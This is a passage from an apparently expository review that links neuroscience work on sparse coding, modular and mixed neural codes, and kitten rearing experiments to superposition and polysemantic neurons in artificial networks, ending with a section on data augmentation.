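Training alternates between finding the best z for each patch, with D fixed, and adjusting D. It must also limit the length of D's columns, since otherwise the model could lower the penalty by making them longer and the values in z smaller.

When the model is trained on natural images, the columns become small, oriented patterns that resemble the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to process vision. The 1997 version of the model used an overcomplete code, meaning it had more patterns than input dimensions.

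The objective also has a statistical interpretation. Suppose an image is Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each zᵢ has a Laplace distribution of scale b, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. The most probable z then minimises the objective with λ = 2σ²/b, so the penalty should be stronger when images are noisier or causes are weaker. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* (2021) notes that a Gaussian distribution for z gives receptive fields that spread across the image, so the heavy tails matter for getting localised ones.

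The rotated pair of features from the beginning of this topic shows how the penalty chooses between mixtures. Let two independent features each be active with probability p, with a value of +1 or −1. If each has its own unit, the average penalty is 2p (leaving out λ). If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, both units respond to each feature, and the penalty is √2 whenever at least one feature is active. The average is √2p(2 − p), so separate units are cheaper when

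p < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

A penalty on squares would be the same for both codes. A penalty on absolute values is lower for the monosemantic code if the features are rare enough, but lower for the mixed code if they are common.

*Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* distinguishes population sparseness, in which few neurons are active at any time, from lifetime sparseness, in which each neuron is active only a small part of the time. A large population can be sparse at every moment even if a few of its neurons fire almost constantly. The paper also shows that sparse coding models can become less sparse while they learn, so a drop in sparseness during an animal's development would not refute sparse coding theory.

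### The energy cost of spikes

Efficiency in Barlow's sense concerns information, but sparse activity also saves energy. In the estimates that Ramos and colleagues collect, transmitting one bit at a chemical synapse uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, which supplies cells with energy, while transmitting one bit with spikes uses one to ten million. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated in 2001 that the brain has enough energy for at most about 15% of its neurons to be active at once. Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex has enough for sustained activity in well under 1% of its neurons. His estimate is consistent with measured average rates of less than one spike per second.

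Even the stricter estimate explains only why few neurons fire. If two features never occur together, a single neuron that responds to both produces no more spikes than two specialised neurons would. Deriving monosemantic neurons from energy use therefore requires further assumptions, which newer theories of modular codes provide.

### Kittens raised on stripes

Hirsch and Spinelli reared kittens with one eye viewing vertical stripes and the other viewing horizontal ones. They found 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields. All of them responded to only one eye, and all but one preferred roughly the orientation that eye had seen. Blakemore and Cooper (1970) described this result in *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* before reporting their own experiment, in which each kitten saw stripes of only one orientation. These kittens had virtually no neurons that responded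 selectively to the missing orientation. When someone moved a vertical stick, the kitten raised with vertical stripes followed it and played with it, while the kitten raised with horizontal stripes ignored it. They did the reverse when the stick was horizontal.

Later results were less consistent, according to the review in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013). Some early studies also found no neurons for the missing orientation, but others found no effect of the stripes. Optical imaging, which reduces the risk of an unrepresentative sample by recording from large regions of cortex, later confirmed that the experienced orientation takes up more space. The increase ranged from about 60% more cortex in one study to three to six times as much in another. The studies differed in the age of the kittens, the length of exposure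 and whether the stripes were on the walls or in goggles.

The precision of the neurons can change as well as their number. *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals* found that kittens that wore goggles had neurons with unusually sharp tuning for the experienced orientation and broader tuning for the others. Neurons whose preferred orientation was close to the experienced one were the most likely to shift towards it.

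Hunt and colleagues tested whether sparse coding could predict such changes. They cut 100,000 pairs of patches, with one patch for each eye, from stereo photographs and altered them to imitate six kinds of abnormal rearing. For example, they blurred one eye's image to imitate covering that eye, and took the two eyes' patches from different places to imitate a squint. They then trained three models: a product of experts (a probabilistic model of sparse responses), independent component analysis (ICA), and k-means clustering. They ran each condition 25 times with different random seeds. The table compares the product-of-experts model with the animals.

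| Rearing condition | Animals | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Most neurons respond to both eyes | 17% of units respond to only one eye |
| Vertical stripes in one eye, horizontal in the other | Far fewer neurons respond to both eyes | 31% respond to only one eye |
| One eye covered | Hardly any response to the covered eye | No unit responds more to the covered eye |
| Eyes covered in turn | 55% to 91% respond to only one eye, depending on the study | 89% respond to only one eye |
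| Squint | About 80% respond to only one eye | 2% respond about equally to both eyes |

The models reproduced the direction of every main change, although the effect of showing each eye different stripes was weaker than in the animals. Only the input differed between conditions, so these results support the view that input statistics cause much of the change. They do not show that the cortex minimises a particular sparse coding objective, because even k-means clustering reproduced most of the results.

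The models differed in one condition, in which one eye was covered most of the time. Normal input to both eyes on 10% of the patches was enough for the product-of-experts and k-means models to recover many units for the covered eye. In real kittens, too, a small amount of normal vision preserves much of that eye's function. The ICA model recovered much less. Hunt and colleagues suspect that it assigned its units to the majority of the input because it had only half as many as the other models. The crowded toy models similarly dropped rare features first.

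The models leave out much of the biology. Animals reared in the dark also develop structured receptive fields, so some of the structure does not come from visual experience. For the stripe conditions, Hunt and colleagues had to leave 10% of the images unfiltered to keep the oriented receptive fields from collapsing. They suggest that these images may stand in for structure that exists before the eyes open, but they did not test this.

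They also proposed testing sparsity more directly by rearing animals with noise in which each pixel has an independent, heavy-tailed value. When they replaced some of the natural images in their models' input with this noise, most receptive fields shrank to small, unoriented spots, even when half the input was still natural. Gaussian noise with the same variance had much less effect. If animals reared with the heavy-tailed noise developed ordinary receptive fields, that would be evidence against sparsity as a main driver of early development, or would show a limit to how much experience can change.

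### The spectrum of responses in mouse visual cortex

Other experiments change what adult animals see and record from large populations of neurons. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice viewing 2,800 natural images. They found that the variance of the nth principal component of the responses was roughly proportional to 1/n. This pattern remained after they whitened the images to remove correlations between pixels, so it did not simply come from the images.

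A perfectly decorrelated code would have equal variance in every component. Stringer and colleagues proved that such a code cannot respond smoothly to its input, because tiny changes in an image would dominate the activity. If the variance of component n is proportional to n^−α and the stimuli vary along d dimensions, smoothness requires

α > 1 + 2/d

The formula can be roughly derived by treating the components as waves over the space of stimuli, ordered from low to high frequency. About k^d waves have a frequency of k or less, so component n has a frequency of about n^(1/d). The effect of a small change in the stimulus depends on variance times squared frequency, summed over all components. This sum is Σ n^(2/d − α), which is finite only when α exceeds 1 + 2/d.

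For natural images, d is very large and the limit is close to 1. The limit is 1.25 for stimuli with eight dimensions and 1.5 for stimuli with four. Stringer and colleagues tested the prediction by reducing natural images to eight and four dimensions. As predicted, the variance fell more steeply when the stimuli had fewer dimensions.

Later analyses cast doubt on the exact exponent reported for natural images. *Bayesian interpolation for power laws in neural data analysis* (Davidovich and Roudi, 2022) reanalysed the recordings with three models of the measurement noise. The estimated exponent for natural images was above or below 1, depending on the recording and the noise model, while for eight-dimensional images it was always well above 1.25. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) used more accurate methods and showed that two exponents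 describe the responses better than one. The later components shrink faster than 1/n, so the population uses substantially fewer dimensions than the original result suggested.

The effect of stimulus dimension has better support. *Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) separated image-related activity from the rest. The exponent was only about 0.73 for all activity, but for image-related activity it was above the theoretical limit and fell as the dimension of the images increased. In macaques, *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also found an exponent near 1, although from only 166 neurons.

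These spectra do not show whether individual neurons are monosemantic, because rotating the responses changes what every neuron responds to but leaves the spectrum the same. The result for stimulus dimension therefore shows that the input affects how many dimensions a population uses, but it does not show how features line up with neurons.

### Objectives that agree and objectives that conflict

Oriented filters are weak evidence for any one theory, since many objectives produce them. Hunt and colleagues note that nearly every variant of sparse coding yields units like V1 simple cells when trained on natural scenes. *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function* derives Olshausen and Field's model as a special case of predictive coding, in which a network learns to predict its input and uses the errors to correct itself.

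In other cases, different efficient coding objectives make opposite predictions. Chalk, Marre and Tkačik (2018), in *Toward a unified theory of efficient, predictive, and sparse coding*, compared neurons that encode past inputs with neurons that encode what is useful for predicting future ones. When noise is low, encoding the past always favours decorrelation. Encoding the future can favour either decorrelating the inputs or making them more correlated, depending on the stimulus statistics. For instance, if a slow, predictable signal is obscured by rapid fluctuations, averaging over time helps predict the future but makes successive responses more similar. For natural movies, the two goals also led to different levels of sparsity and kinds of motion tuning.

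Lian and Burkitt (2025), in *Relating sparse and predictive coding to divisive normalization*, nevertheless combine sparse and predictive coding in one two-layer model. Their work need not contradict that of Chalk and colleagues, because a prediction in Lian and Burkitt's model is a reconstruction of the current input, while Chalk and colleagues study information about later inputs. Price and Gavornik (2022), in *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, warn that researchers in this field often use the same terms for different things.

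A more basic objection is that almost any neural code looks optimal for some goal. Kim (2022), in *Evolution as Explanation*, argues that this makes the general claim of optimality impossible to falsify, and that random genetic drift may explain some inefficient codes better. Barlow later decided that he had overemphasised compression and that redundancy is useful. V1 has many times more neurons than it needs to represent its input, so it does not compress in any simple sense. Kim's point about drift has a parallel in artificial networks, where polysemantic neurons can arise from random starting weights without any benefit to the network. The objection about falsifiability applies less to a specific objective that predicts the outcome of a new rearing experiment, since that prediction can fail.

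### Sparse codes, superposition and compressed sensing

The sparse coding model and the toy model of superposition share the same additive equation, written x = Dz in sparse coding and h = Wf in the toy model. But sparse coding starts from the mixture x and finds the sparse values z, while the toy model starts from sparse features f and learns to mix them into h. An image patch x in sparse coding therefore corresponds to the hidden layer h in the toy model.

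| | Retinal decorrelation | Sparse coding | ReLU toy model | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Correlated light signals | Image patch | Sparse features | Activations of another network |
| Size of the code | Limited by the optic nerve | Often larger than the input | Smaller than the input | Usually much larger than the input |
| Goal | Transmit information | Reconstruct the image | Reconstruct features, weighted by importance | Reconstruct the activations |
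| Limit or cost | Channel capacity | Penalty on activity | Number of hidden dimensions | Penalty or cap on activity |
| Noise | In the receptors and the channel | Assumed in the image | None added, but interference acts like noise | Usually none added |
| Sparsity | Not required | Imposed on the code | Present in the input | Imposed on the code |

These differences can reverse the effect of a data statistic. When features become rarer, a toy model with too few dimensions stores more of them in shared dimensions, which tends to make its neurons polysemantic. In sparse coding with plenty of units, rarer features lower the activity penalty for giving each one its own unit, as the calculation with the rotated pair showed. Whether sparse data produce monosemantic neurons therefore depends on whether the network is short of dimensions or penalized for activity.

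The sparse autoencoder's objective comes almost unchanged from Olshausen and Field. The main difference is speed, because sparse coding has to search for the best z separately for every input, while a sparse autoencoder learns an encoder that estimates it in one step. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers applied sparse coding to word vectors before they used sparse autoencoders on language models. In one such study from 2015, people tried to pick out an intruder from a list of words that otherwise all scored highly on one dimension. They succeeded 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with the sparse ones.

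The bottleneck in the toy model is closer to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a sparse vector from a small number of measurements. Elhage and colleagues point out the connection. If a vector f has d entries and only K of them are nonzero, then m suitable measurements h = Wf are enough to recover it when m is of the order of

K log(d/K)

One way to recover a sparse vector from its measurements h is to choose, among all vectors z with Wz = h, the one with the smallest Σ|zᵢ|. A random W works with high probability, so it can be chosen without knowing which entries will be nonzero. In 2012, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky reviewed how these results could apply to brains, which often have to pass signals from many neurons through fewer fibres.

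The formula has the same form as the critical width E log(d/E) that Guo and colleagues found for storing all features in the toy model. However, compressed sensing usually recovers features by searching for the best sparse vector, while the toy model applies a single matrix and a ReLU. Compressed sensing may therefore recover features from the toy model's hidden layer that the model's own readout cannot separate. Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing to argue that sparse coding can recover features from superposition, though not their order, if the features are sparse enough for the number of dimensions and the activations depend linearly on them.

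## When energy costs give each neuron one job: theories of modular and mixed codes

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that, for a simple class of codes, an energy cost can make each neuron respond to only one feature if firing rates cannot be negative. Researchers in this area call the features "sources". A code is modular if each neuron responds to at most one source, which makes every neuron monosemantic, and mixed otherwise.

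### The cost of keeping a mixed neuron positive

Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each have mean zero and values between −1 and 1. A neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a bias, which must be large enough to keep the activity nonnegative. The energy cost is the average squared activity, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

1. In the modular code, the neurons are s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1. Both biases are 1, so their squares add up to 2.
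2. Now rotate the code by 45 degrees, so that the neurons are (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b and (s₂ − s₁)/√2 + b. Since the sources are independent, both sometimes take their lowest values together, and the first sum then falls to −√2. The second sum falls equally low on other inputs. Both biases must therefore be √2, and their squares add up to 4.

The rotation leaves the total variance unchanged. If the sources are uniformly distributed, this variance is 2/3, so the modular code uses 8/3 units of energy and the mixed one uses 14/3. If sources range from −a to a, mixing two of them in a neuron with weights w₁ and w₂ adds 2a²|w₁||w₂| to its energy use. With the total variance held fixed, the codes that use the least energy are therefore exactly the modular ones.

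The argument does not require the sources to be rare. In simulations, Whittington and colleagues found that small linear networks became modular only when they combined non-negative activity with penalties on both activity and weights. Sparsity penalties did not have the same effect. Deep ReLU networks given nonlinear versions of the sources had mixed neurons in early layers and modular neurons in later ones.

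### A loophole for nonlinear codes

A second theorem covered networks that receive only mixtures of the sources and have to reconstruct those mixtures. A corrected version of the paper explains that the published theorem was wrong because its proof did not account for codes in which neurons respond nonlinearly to the sources.

The counterexample uses four neurons. Two of them carry the positive and negative parts of (s₁ + s₂)/√2, and the other two do the same for (s₁ − s₂)/√2. None needs a bias, because each neuron is silent when the other neuron in its pair is active. Every neuron is mixed, but the code's energy use is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with the same total readout weight.

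Splitting s₁ and s₂ themselves into positive and negative parts also has an energy cost of 2/3. For these sources, modular and mixed codes therefore have the same energy cost once neurons can split a variable in two. The theorem does not guarantee that ReLU networks and real neurons will be modular, because they are nonlinear. The evidence that they often are modular comes from experiments.

Whether it is worthwhile to split a variable between two neurons depends on how sparse the variable is. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) derives the threshold for a single non-negative variable. One neuron is enough if the variable's probability of being exactly zero exceeds its squared mean divided by its mean square. For a feature that is active with probability p and uniform between 0 and 1 when active, this means p < 4/7. More common features get a pair of neurons,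 one for high values and one for low values. Dorrell and colleagues use this result to explain why the retina, which has a dense code, splits variables into ON and OFF channels, while sparse cortical codes do not.

### The square and its missing corner

Independence is a stronger condition than the argument requires. A neuron's bias depends on the lowest value its weighted sum reaches, so the result depends on whether the sources can take their extreme values together, even if they rarely do. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) turns this observation into an exact condition.

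Their theorem concerns a linear autoencoder with more neurons than sources. It computes

z = W_in s + b_in and s = W_out z + b_out, with z ≥ 0

and must reconstruct every example in a finite dataset exactly. Among all such networks, the best one minimises the average of ‖z‖² plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Let s̄ be the sources with their means subtracted, and flip signs where necessary so that each source's minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The best code is then modular if and only if every set of weights w that mixes sources satisfies

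(min w · s̄)² + Σ wⱼwₖ E[s̄ⱼs̄ₖ] > Σ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

where the first sum runs over all j ≠ k. The left side is what a mixed neuron costs and the right side is what separate neurons cost, leaving out variance terms that both share. The strength of the weight penalty, λ, does not appear because a modular code also has the lowest weight cost.

The smallest interesting dataset has two sources that are each −1 or 1, so the examples are the corners of a square. The table compares a neuron that responds to s₁ + s₂ with two separate neurons that use the same weights.

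| Equally common combinations | Energy of two separate neurons | Energy of one mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|
| All four corners | 4 | 6 |
| All except (−1, −1) | 8/3 | 4/3 |

When the data include all four corners, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2 and takes the values 4, 2, 2 and 0. Without the corner where both sources are low, s₁ + s₂ is never negative, so the neuron needs no bias and takes the values 2, 0 and 0. The separate neurons that use the least energy are then 1 − s₁ and 1 − s₂, which use 4/3 each.

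A single mixed neuron cannot encode both sources, so it cannot replace the two separate neurons. But the network can add a weak mixed neuron and weaken the separate ones to compensate. This saves energy and barely changes the weight penalty, so the best code is no longer modular.

The mixed neuron in this example is active for only one of the three combinations, (1, 1). Whether it is monosemantic depends on which variables the researcher treats as features. It is polysemantic if the features are s₁ and s₂, but monosemantic if they are the three combinations.

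Dorrell and colleagues also give the condition a geometric form. For uncorrelated sources between −1 and 1, the best code is modular if a circle of radius 1 around the origin fits inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every example. The circle fits inside a full square, but not inside one with a large enough triangle missing from a corner. If the sources are correlated, the circle becomes an ellipse. For a uniformly filled square, the inequality implies that mixing becomes better once the missing triangle is larger than about 7% of the area.

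Strongly dependent sources can still get separate neurons. Suppose all four corners occur, but the two sources agree in 99% of examples, which gives them a correlation of 0.98. Both s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂ still reach −2, so the inequality holds for every mixture. In general, sources get separate neurons whenever all their extreme values occur in every combination, a property called range independence. This property is sufficient but not necessary, since the sources also get separate neurons when the square is missing only a small corner.

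The prediction for such rare combinations assumes that reconstruction must be perfect. Dorrell and colleagues tested a square in which one corner had a probability of 0.01. The code was modular when reconstruction errors were penalized heavily, but became mixed when they were penalized less, because it was then better to reconstruct the rare corner badly. In a network trained on an ordinary loss, a combination probably has to be common enough to affect the loss before it can keep two features in separate neurons.

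### Cutting corners in nonlinear networks

The theorem is exact only for the linear autoencoder, where removing a single critical example switched the best code from modular to mixed. For nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues tested the looser predictions that removing corners should cause more mixing than removing other data, and that correlations should reduce modularity relatively little if they leave the corners in place.

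One ReLU network received images with a single lit pixel and was trained to identify which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. When region and position were independent, separate hidden neurons encoded them. Removing combinations from the corners of the nine-by-nine grid of regions and positions made the neurons increasingly mixed. Removing the diagonal did not have this effect, and correlations that preserved the corners mixed the neurons less, even when they made the variables just as dependent by an information-theoretic measure.

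The researchers found the same pattern in a nonlinear autoencoder and in a model trained to reconstruct realistic images of a robot arm and objects. The image model strongly penalised weights and allowed each unit only a limited set of values, but did not require neurons to be non-negative. This suggests that other restrictions on individual units can have a similar effect.

They also trained recurrent networks, which update their activity step by step, to produce two cosine waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, the faster wave is always at its maximum when the slower one is at either extreme. Two corners of the waves' joint range are therefore missing, and the networks used mixed neurons. When the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the waves eventually come close to every combination of values, and the networks used separate neurons for each wave.

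These experiments changed the data while keeping the type of network fixed, so they are good evidence that the shape of the data affects how features line up with neurons. But most of them used activity penalties that are not part of ordinary training. Without the constraints, the network in the pixel task did not separate the two variables even when they were independent.

### Grid cells and rewards

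Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Two studies from 2019 reported different effects of reward on these cells. Boccara and colleagues found that the grids warped towards rewarded locations, so the neurons carried information about both position and reward. Butler and colleagues found that the grids rotated but continued to encode only position.

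Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether position and reward were independent. But in both experiments, some places were much more likely than others to contain a reward. Dorrell and colleagues point out that the animals in Butler's experiment also searched for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of position and reward was possible. In Boccara's experiment, the possible reward locations stayed fixed for a whole day, which ruled out many combinations.

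To test this explanation, Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track position and displacement from a reward. They varied the share of simulated rooms with fixed reward locations. The neurons stayed modular as this share rose and became mixed only when every room had fixed rewards. The simulation reproduces the contrast between the two studies, but nobody has yet confirmed the explanation in animals by changing only the range of combinations.

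Another simulation shows how correlated data can make modular neurons look mixed. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated but range-independent, and each of its neurons encoded one object. If a researcher knew about only two of the objects, the neurons for the third would appear to respond to both. Researchers studying a language model could make the same mistake, since a neuron for an unlabelled feature may correlate with several labelled features.

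### What mixed neurons make possible

Many neurons in the brain respond to several variables, a property called mixed selectivity. The best-known argument for it is about computation rather than energy. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) argued that mixed neurons let later neurons compute many more functions with a simple readout.

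Suppose two variables, a and b, are each 0 or 1, and each is represented by its own neuron. A later neuron that compares a weighted sum of the two with a threshold can compute "a and b" or "a or b", but not XOR, which is true when exactly one of them is 1. It can make 14 of the 16 possible divisions of the four input combinations into two groups. Adding a neuron that is active only when a and b are both 1 makes all 16 possible. With three variables, separate neurons allow 104 of the 256 possible divisions, and adding enough neurons that respond to combinations of variables allows all 256.

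Mixing is useful only if it is nonlinear. A neuron that responds to a + b adds nothing, because the readout could have computed the sum itself. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, linear mixing is rare in recordings. The theorem about missing corners covers only linear codes, so it is hard to use as an explanation of the brain's mixed neurons. However, the nonlinear networks trained on data with missing corners also developed mixed neurons.

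Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. The activity had many dimensions, as nonlinear mixing predicts, but its dimensionality collapsed when the animals made errors. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice performing a navigation task in which the correct turn depended on the XOR of a remembered cue and a visible one. Neurons in the posterior cortex combined the two cues, and the most useful ones responded to a single type of trial. Like the neuron in the square with three corners, such a neuron mixes the cues but responds selectively to one combination of them.

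Mixing may also help when no XOR is involved. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixed codes transmit information more reliably and efficiently, regardless of the task or type of readout. The researchers tested this on recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys doing a task in which combining the two features would not have helped with any decision. The energy theories leave out noise, so they omit this benefit. "Efficient" codes can therefore be modular or mixed, depending on whether reliability is part of the goal.

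When an experiment presents every combination of its variables, an energy cost alone favours separate neurons, while a need for nonlinear readouts favours mixed ones. Whittington and colleagues suggest that animals rely on mixed codes when they have practised a small number of trial types, and on modular codes when they must handle new combinations. The evidence so far does not settle how common each kind of code is. The Transmitter's *most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports that Stefano Fusi, one of Rigotti's co-authors, and colleagues found few distinct functional groups of neurons in mouse cortex, but do not rule out more selective neurons in more realistic tasks.

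### Spare neurons and scarce dimensions

The theorem about missing corners assumes that there are more neurons than sources and that a linear readout recovers every source exactly. A layer that stores more features than it has dimensions cannot meet these conditions. Such a layer must have polysemantic neurons, whereas in the energy theories a modular code could store the same information as a mixed one.

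The energy theories also differ from the ReLU toy model of superposition in that how features line up with individual neurons matters, because activity is non-negative. In the toy model, the hidden layer can take negative values, and rotating it changes nothing as long as the readout rotates too. Data statistics therefore determine the angles between feature directions but not how those directions line up with individual neurons.

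A low rate of co-activation can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how many neurons are available. Suppose two features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and both are active with probability r. Two separate neurons use 2p energy on average, and a single neuron that responds to their sum uses 2p + 2r. With neurons to spare, even a small r is a reason to keep the features apart, and at r = 0 the two options use equal energy. When a layer has more features than neurons, a small r instead favours sharing a dimension.

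Ordinary networks fall somewhere between these cases. Dorrell and colleagues compare their constraints to ReLU activations and weight decay, which are both common, but most training does not penalise activity. Large language models probably have more features than neurons. The theory is therefore more likely to apply to wide ReLU layers with few features. Even there, it describes the lowest-energy code, which training may not reach because of chance overlaps at initialisation.

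### Recovering the sources from the data

The sources behind a dataset are identifiable if the data and the method determine them uniquely, apart from their order and scale. Independence does not guarantee this, because if two independent sources are Gaussian with equal variance, every rotation of them has the same distribution, and no method can distinguish the original pair from its rotations. Independent component analysis can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if they are not Gaussian, but independence alone does not identify the sources of arbitrary nonlinear mixtures.

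The range condition is another way to get identifiability, but it changes when a network receives mixtures of the sources instead of the sources themselves. Dorrell and colleagues found the exact condition for linear mixtures x = As in *Convex Efficient Coding*. If two columns of A point in similar directions, the weight penalty pushes the network to encode those two sources in similar directions. This can produce mixed neurons where perpendicular columns would have produced modular ones, or the reverse. Predicting whether neurons will be modular therefore requires knowing how the sources appear in the input as well as how they are distributed.

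The same paper shows that if the neurons' responses are different enough from one another, every optimal code contains the same set of neurons, because any rotation other than a reordering would make some activity negative. Much of the underlying theory assumes more neurons than data points, which neither brains nor large networks have, but the results also hold for smaller populations if the best code needs few neurons.

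Klindt and colleagues study identifiability in networks without an energy constraint. They build on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss. Under certain assumptions about how the data arise, the best possible classifier represents the underlying variables up to a linear transformation, even if the images depend on those variables nonlinearly. The activations contain the variables, but each one can be spread over many neurons, so sparse coding is needed as a second step to find their directions.

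The two steps rest on different assumptions. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as variables and places the variables on a sphere, while the sparse coding step is meant for sparse variables that outnumber the dimensions. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. They also cite a proof that sparse autoencoders, because of their simple encoders, cannot recover sparse variables as well as the best methods. A sparse autoencoder could therefore miss some of the right features even if the network contains them.

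Their evidence for the linear step is encouraging but limited. In an image model, adding the activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball approximates the activations for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave a statistically significant result, but adding the images' pixels instead of their activations did not. This supports the additive model of features but does not test whether the variables are identifiable.

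Klindt and colleagues found in earlier work, on image networks and on recordings of neural responses to images, that suitable combinations of neurons were on average more interpretable than single neurons. Some features in both kinds of system therefore do not line up with single neurons. The extent of this mismatch seems to vary within the brain, since population codes are common in areas that control movement but less so in visual areas. They list the reason for this difference as an open question.

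## Data augmentation and adversarial training: what changes in the features

Data augmentation randomly changes training examples and keeps their labels. A classifier might see the same photograph of a dog mirrored in one pass through the data, cropped in the next and slightly tilted in a third. Because augmentation changes the inputs and not the network, it is a convenient way to test whether feature statistics matter outside toy models. In adversarial training, an algorithm instead searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the result.

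### Predictions for flips, crops and noise

Augmentation can make a property uninformative. If most terriers in a dataset happen to face left, facing left helps to identify them until random flips make both orientations equally common. In the terms of the toy models, the property becomes less important, so a layer with more features than dimensions should drop it sooner.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* describes a skin cancer classifier that relied on band-aids, rulers and reddish skin in the photographs. Researchers removed the images with these artefacts, pasted artificial artefacts onto other images at random and retrained the network, which made it much less sensitive to them. Deleting the 40 neurons (out of 512) that responded to artefacts reduced this sensitivity only slightly. The experiment measured how much the network relied on the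 artefacts, but not whether they shared neurons with other features.

Cropping cuts some features out of the image, which makes features rarer and separates some that used to appear together. Suppose two features always occur together in the full images, and each survives a crop independently with probability ½. When one is visible, the other is visible half the time. This is below the threshold of 4/7 from the earlier calculation for two features in one dimension, so cropping should switch the best solution from merging the features to representing them in opposite directions. The network could then tell them apart, although they would still share a dimension. Neighbouring parts, such as an eye and an ear, usually survive a crop together, so their arrangement should change less.

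Noise affects the strength of features. If a feature has mean zero, variance v and kurtosis k, and independent Gaussian noise of variance s adds to its value, the kurtosis becomes

3 + (k − 3) v² / (v + s)²

If a feature has kurtosis k = 100, adding equally strong noise lowers the kurtosis to about 27. In the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis exceeds 3. Noise should therefore narrow the range of importances over which features share dimensions, but never eliminate sharing.

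Other effects of augmentation should increase crowding. When augmentation often hides a dog's head, the legs and tail become more useful for classifying it, so more features matter. Flips also create features that the original data hardly contained, like mirrored writing. Augmentation also replaces exact copies of an example with slightly different ones, which should favour storing features over memorising examples.

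These predictions all come from toy models trained without augmentation. Some imply that augmentation makes neurons more polysemantic and others less, so we can't predict the overall effect from the theory.

### Polysemanticity scores at three levels of augmentation

The most direct test is in the supplement to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The researchers trained four image classifiers on 26 ImageNet classes of animals and objects, using no augmentation, a default set of random crops and flips, or a strong set that added rotations of up to 10 degrees and random changes in sharpness. They computed the polysemanticity score described earlier for each neuron in the second-to-last layer, using the neuron's top 50 images and the image model DINOv2. A higher score means a more polysemantic neuron.

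The table gives average scores in percent. Its last two columns give the change, in percentage points, from two other experiments on the same kinds of network.

| Network | No augmentation | Default | Strong | 26 classes instead of 2 | Sparsity loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 89.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 | +6.6 | −24.5 |
| ResNet50 | 85.5 | 90.3 | 88.9 | +2.1 | −1.6 |
| VGG-13 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 83.7 | −2.2 | −0.1 |
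| VGG-13 with batch normalisation | 84.2 | 84.9 | 85.0 | +1.9 | −13.0 |

ResNet50 scored almost five points higher with the default augmentation than with none, and ResNet34 almost two points higher. The VGG networks' scores hardly changed. The researchers see no clear trend, and they don't report how much these scores vary across seeds.

Another of their experiments suggests that the ResNet50 result could be due to chance. They scored checkpoints of the same type of network from a longer training run in which augmentation did not change. The scores ranged from 85.9% to 90.1%, which is nearly as wide as the range in the table. Between two successive checkpoints, 40 passes through the data apart, the score fell by 3.3 points.

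The scores can change a lot when the neurons change. A sparsity loss, which penalised activations in the scored layer, lowered the scores by 24.5 points in one network and 13 in another, but barely affected the other two. Training on 26 classes, rather than only separating animals from objects, changed the scores by two to seven points, raising some and lowering others. The effect of augmentation is therefore small compared with the largest effects of the sparsity loss, but not clearly smaller than the effect of a harder task.

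Augmentation may still have changed what the neurons represented. In VGG-13 without batch normalisation, the default set of augmentations raised clarity (the average similarity between a neuron's top images) from 34.3% to 41.8%, but lowered the polysemanticity score by only 1.6 points.

### Ordered paths through the space of representations

*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) studied whole layers instead of single neurons. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and other networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with various kinds and strengths of augmentation. They recorded how each network responded to the same 10,000 unaltered test images, to see how augmentation affects the representation of the originals. Augmentation is often described as collapsing all variants of an image onto one point, which covers only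 the altered images.

To compare two networks, He and colleagues computed a distance between their responses at one layer.

1. Collect each network's responses in a matrix with one row per image. Subtract the average response and rescale the matrix to length 1, which gives Z₁ and Z₂.
2. Find the rotation or reflection Q that brings Z₂ as close as possible to Z₁.
3. Take the remaining angle between them as the distance, arccos(Tr(Z₁ᵀZ₂Q)).

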